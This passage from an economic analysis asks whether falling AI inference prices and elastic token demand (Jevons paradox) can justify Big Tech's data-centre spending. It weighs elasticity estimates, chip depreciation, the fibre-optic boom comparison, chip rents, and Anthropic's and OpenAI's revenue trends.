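| Data | Growth in tokens | Growth in spending | Fall in average price | Measured elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 2025 (a16z) | 5-fold | 1.7-fold | 67% | 1.5 |
| Bain, 2025 (Rogelberg) | 5.5-fold | 2.75-fold | 50% | 2.5 |
| Ramp (Tunguz) | 11.1-fold | 4.7-fold | 58% | 2.8 |
| OpenRouter (Tunguz) | 50-fold | 21-fold | 58% | 4.5 |

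All four estimates are above one, but none of them separates the effect of price from better models, new customers, longer tasks or caching. Tunguz acknowledges in his footnotes that average prices mix actual price cuts with moves to cheaper models and caching discounts, and that Ramp's card data miss large contracts that companies sign directly with AI developers. He also cites the jump in Anthropic's sales growth after it released Claude Opus 4.5, which lowered the cost of a task. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of price either.

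Lower prices raised Ramp customers' spending only if their spending would have grown less than 4.7-fold at the old prices. If better models and new customers alone would have raised token use 4.7-fold, the true elasticity is one, and the price cuts added nothing to spending. If they would have raised it sixfold, the elasticity is about 0.7, and the price cuts reduced spending.

Other causes could plausibly have produced growth of that size, since agents' token use on OpenRouter rose 14-fold in six months. But some of the agents would have been too expensive to run at the old prices, so lower prices account for part of that growth, which raises the elasticity estimate again. The Ramp data are consistent with an elasticity above or below one.

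## Does cheaper inference justify the spending on data centres and larger models?

Investors who use Jevons paradox to defend building data centres need four things to be true. Token prices must keep falling. Demand must be elastic enough for total spending to rise as prices fall. The extra money must reach the companies that paid for the capacity, and it must arrive before their chips age and their debts fall due.

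Jevons paradox supports only the claim that demand for inference is elastic. It assumes efficiency gains, so it is not evidence that they will continue. It also does not show that the companies building data centres now will receive the extra spending, which could go to a rival that buys better chips two years later. Nor does it show that the spending will be enough, since cheaper tokens could raise it by 30% and still leave it far below the cost of the data centres.

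### What the data centres cost

Amazon expects capital expenditure (capex) of about $220 billion in 2026, and Microsoft expects about $170 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Adding the forecasts of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, brings the total to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year before.

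Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If all four companies divided their 2026 capex this way, and the buildings lasted 20 years, depreciation on those purchases would be about $92 billion a year, excluding electricity, staff and interest. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in roughly $118 billion a year in autumn 2026. The comparison is crude because the four companies also use the equipment for search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing, but it roughly indicates how much revenue AI has to bring in.

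The spending is harder to justify because chips earn less as they age. Suppose a chip running at full capacity produces $100 of tokens in its first year, and the price of a token then halves every year. Over six years the chip earns $197, about a third of the $600 it would have earned at a constant price. Elastic demand doesn't help its owner, because the chip can't produce more tokens and the extra sales go to owners of newer chips. The owner does much better if prices fall because of software that also lets old chips produce more.

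Although a16z is broadly optimistic, it mentions a comparison with American shale wells, which produced plenty of cash at first but much less by their third year.

### Dubach's objection and the fibre-optic boom

*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) argues that token use is rising about as fast as token prices are falling, so cheaper inference alone doesn't increase revenue. Customers of Google's model-access service used 4.6 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while the price of a fixed level of capability was falling five- to tenfold a year. Dubach admits that this comparison proves nothing by itself, since Google doesn't sell its tokens at fixed-capability prices. Multiplying the two rates would imply that Google's revenue from the service had fallen, but his figures don't establish that.

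His example of a bank is more persuasive. The bank approves $2 million for AI contract review, and its supplier then cuts token prices tenfold. The bank can review ten times as many contracts for the same money, but its head of operations will struggle to justify a bigger budget for a product that has become cheaper.

Budgets do change eventually, and other departments may want the tool once it is cheap. Dubach thinks the large sums would have to come from what companies now spend on labour, and that suppliers are pursuing that money by charging for results instead of tokens. If that works, demand could be very elastic, much as it was for coal once steam power became cheap enough to replace horses. But a lower price would not be enough, because companies would also have to trust AI with the work.

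The fibre-optic boom of about 2000 is the usual example of investors losing money while use kept growing. Divergent Compute's *Jevons or DWDM?*, a commentary on AI finance, puts the debt-financed investment of 1996–2001 at half a trillion dollars. In the same years, engineers learned to send many wavelengths of light down one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground by ten to a hundred. Internet traffic kept rising through the crash that followed, but shareholders lost more than $2 trillion. These are a commentator's round numbers, but added capacity can hurt investors even as use grows, whether or not the figures are exact.

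If traffic grows eightfold while new cable and better equipment raise capacity 50-fold, a network that was 80% full ends up 13% full. Carrying one more message costs its owners close to nothing, so they will accept almost any price above that, and at such prices the lenders don't get their money back.

Software that reduces the compute needed per token has a similar effect on installed chips. Each owner welcomes it, but it expands everyone's capacity at once. Unlike fibre, chips use a lot of electricity, so their owners would switch them off before prices fell to nearly zero. But a chip that sits idle for three years loses much of its value, whereas unused fibre could wait years for traffic to catch up.

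Divergent Compute proposes testing whether AI revenue grows more than tenfold when the price falls tenfold. This test is too strict, because revenue can grow tenfold after such a cut only if customers buy a hundred times as many tokens, which requires an elasticity of two. Investors need revenue to cover the cost of the capacity, however many tokens it can produce.

### Do shortages answer the objection?

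The main reply to the comparison with fibre is that today's chips are busy, whereas much of the fibre went unused. a16z even says that if real consumption keeps growing, the size of the build-out is "sort of besides the point". Tunguz reports that in July 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was still short of supply, and Amazon's Andy Jassy expected to lack enough capacity in 2026 and 2027. According to Chittum, Amy Hood said in October that Microsoft "still" had more demand than supply.

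These executives have an interest in saying that capacity is short, but they are also spending their companies' money on that belief, and the shortages are probably real. The shortages are evidence that customers want more capacity at current prices than exists, but much weaker evidence of what customers will pay after several hundred billion dollars' worth of new capacity opens.

Suppose cloud companies double their capacity and rents adjust until customers use all of it. If the elasticity of demand for compute is two, rents fall by 29% and total rental income rises by 41%. If it is one, rents halve and income stays the same, but there are twice as many chips to pay for. If it is 0.5, rents fall by 75% and income halves. A shortage limits the fall in rents, because customers on the waiting list will take some of the new capacity at the old price. Demand may also grow for other reasons during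 construction, but neither effect helps for long if capacity keeps growing faster than demand.

Some of the demand for chips also comes from AI companies that are spending their investors' money. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Its orders fill data centres as orders paid for out of revenue would, but they depend on investors continuing to fund it.

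### Falling token prices and rising chip rents

Token prices fell in 2026, while the price of renting the chips that produce them rose. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Silicon Data's index of token prices fell 54% from its peak in late May, to below $1 per million tokens by late October. Ramp's index, which covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48% from its February peak. Over the year to November, chip rents at specialist cloud companies rose 48%, and CoreWeave, one of the largest, was charging customers 30–50% more when they renewed, according to Tunguz.

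*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) concludes that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge, and that the gap is growing. That doesn't follow from the two indexes, because chips are rented by the hour and the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a chip produces in that hour.

If the price of a token halves while rents rise by half, a provider has to cut the compute per token by two-thirds to keep the same markup. If it only halves the compute, its markup falls by a third. Tunguz thinks AI companies' savings have outpaced the rise in rents, through smaller models, reuse of earlier results, and software that sends easy questions to cheap models. Part of the fall in the token indexes also comes from caching and from customers switching to cheaper models, which cost less to serve. So whether margins are shrinking can't be determined from the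 price indexes alone.

When Anthropic filed to go public, it reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It explained that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals, and had taken a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Excluding the donations and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

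Rising rents therefore help companies that own chips, or that rented them cheaply for several years, and hurt those that need more chips at short notice. If rents fall, companies with long contracts will overpay. Customers gain from cheaper tokens either way. Anthropic is betting heavily that it will need the capacity, and has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

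Rents may already be starting to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026. This is compatible with the 48% rise, since rents could fall for several weeks and still be well above their level a year earlier.

### Anthropic's growth and OpenAI's pause

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence for the investors' case. It rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of it came from customers' use of tokens. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

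Price cuts explain very little of Anthropic's sales growth. The company estimates that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so they lowered prices by 3.4% on average. Sales at constant prices grew by 52%. Attributing that growth to the price cuts would imply an elasticity of 12, which is implausibly high. Better models and longer tasks are far more likely causes. Investors in data centres may not care what caused the growth as long as it brings in revenue, but it isn't evidence for Jevons paradox.

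OpenAI's figures are less encouraging. Its annualised revenue, a recent period's revenue extended to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own target, Forlini reports. Insiders attributed the pause to customers who hadn't increased their spending, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. (Earlier reports of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the two companies' totals aren't directly comparable. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the lower figure.)

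OpenAI had cut prices sharply in July, so flat revenue in the autumn could mean that extra use only just made up for lower prices, or that customers left. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move between providers when a new model comes out. One company's revenue is therefore weak evidence of how elastic demand is across the whole market.

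Ramp's customers are a broader sample, and their token spending was flat in August and September even as their use rose. Spending on OpenRouter followed a similar pattern later in the autumn. Kharazian told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, which is some evidence against the idea that the heaviest users will find endless new uses for cheap tokens.

Two things could explain why Ramp's data show flat spending in the same quarter that Anthropic's revenue grew 47%. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, which Ramp's card data miss, as Tunguz notes. Quarterly totals also lag behind monthly ones. Anthropic's revenue had grown 144% in the second quarter, or about 35% a month if growth was steady. If monthly revenue had then risen 12% in July and stayed flat through September, the third-quarter total would still have been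 47% higher than the second-quarter total. Growth may well have continued, but the quarterly figure doesn't rule out a plateau.

### Can cheaper inference pay for larger models?

AI companies have improved their models partly by using more compute to train each generation, and someone has to pay for that to continue. One argument is that efficiency frees compute. If engineers halve the compute needed per token, a company can serve the same customers with half its chips and use the rest to train a larger model or let existing models reason for longer.

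A company that doubles the efficiency of its inference can free chips if customers don't buy many more tokens, but Jevons paradox requires them to buy many more. If the company passes the saving on and the price elasticity of demand is above one, the extra tokens need more chips than the efficiency gain freed, though revenue also rises and can pay for new ones. If the elasticity is one, the extra tokens occupy all the freed chips and bring in no extra revenue. The company could instead keep its prices up, which would free half its chips until a competitor undercut it.

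Flat revenue would probably slow scaling but not stop it. If each generation of chips delivers twice the performance for the price, a company with a constant budget can still double its compute each generation. Investors can also fund growth that revenue doesn't cover. Landymore reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

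The stronger reply is that customers will pay more for models that can do new things. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and the price of Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, according to Tunguz. He calculates that the most expensive group of models costs 13 times as much as the cheapest and scores about a fifth higher on measured intelligence. Customers do buy at these prices. Dubach cites a survey in which open models handled 19% of companies' tokens but received 4% of their spending, which implies that the average token from other models cost more than five times as much as one from an open model.

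This is a claim about quality, and it could be true even if price had no effect on token use. Suppose a law firm spends $10,000 a month on tokens, then switches to a new model that costs twice as much per token but can draft contracts the old one always got wrong. The firm buys the same number of tokens and now spends $20,000 a month. This isn't Jevons paradox, because nothing got cheaper and the firm is paying more for work it couldn't buy before.

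Larger models also cost more to run. Dubach cites MIT researchers' estimate that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. So some of the higher price covers higher running costs, and only the rest can pay for the next training run.

How much remains depends on how long a new model stays ahead. As the price of a given level of capability falls, cheaper models catch up, and customers who don't need the best model can switch. "You can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done," Kharazian told Phillips. A new model can also fail to attract more spending. Several early testers received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 poorly, and Forlini reports that this was at least partly to blame for the company's flat revenue.
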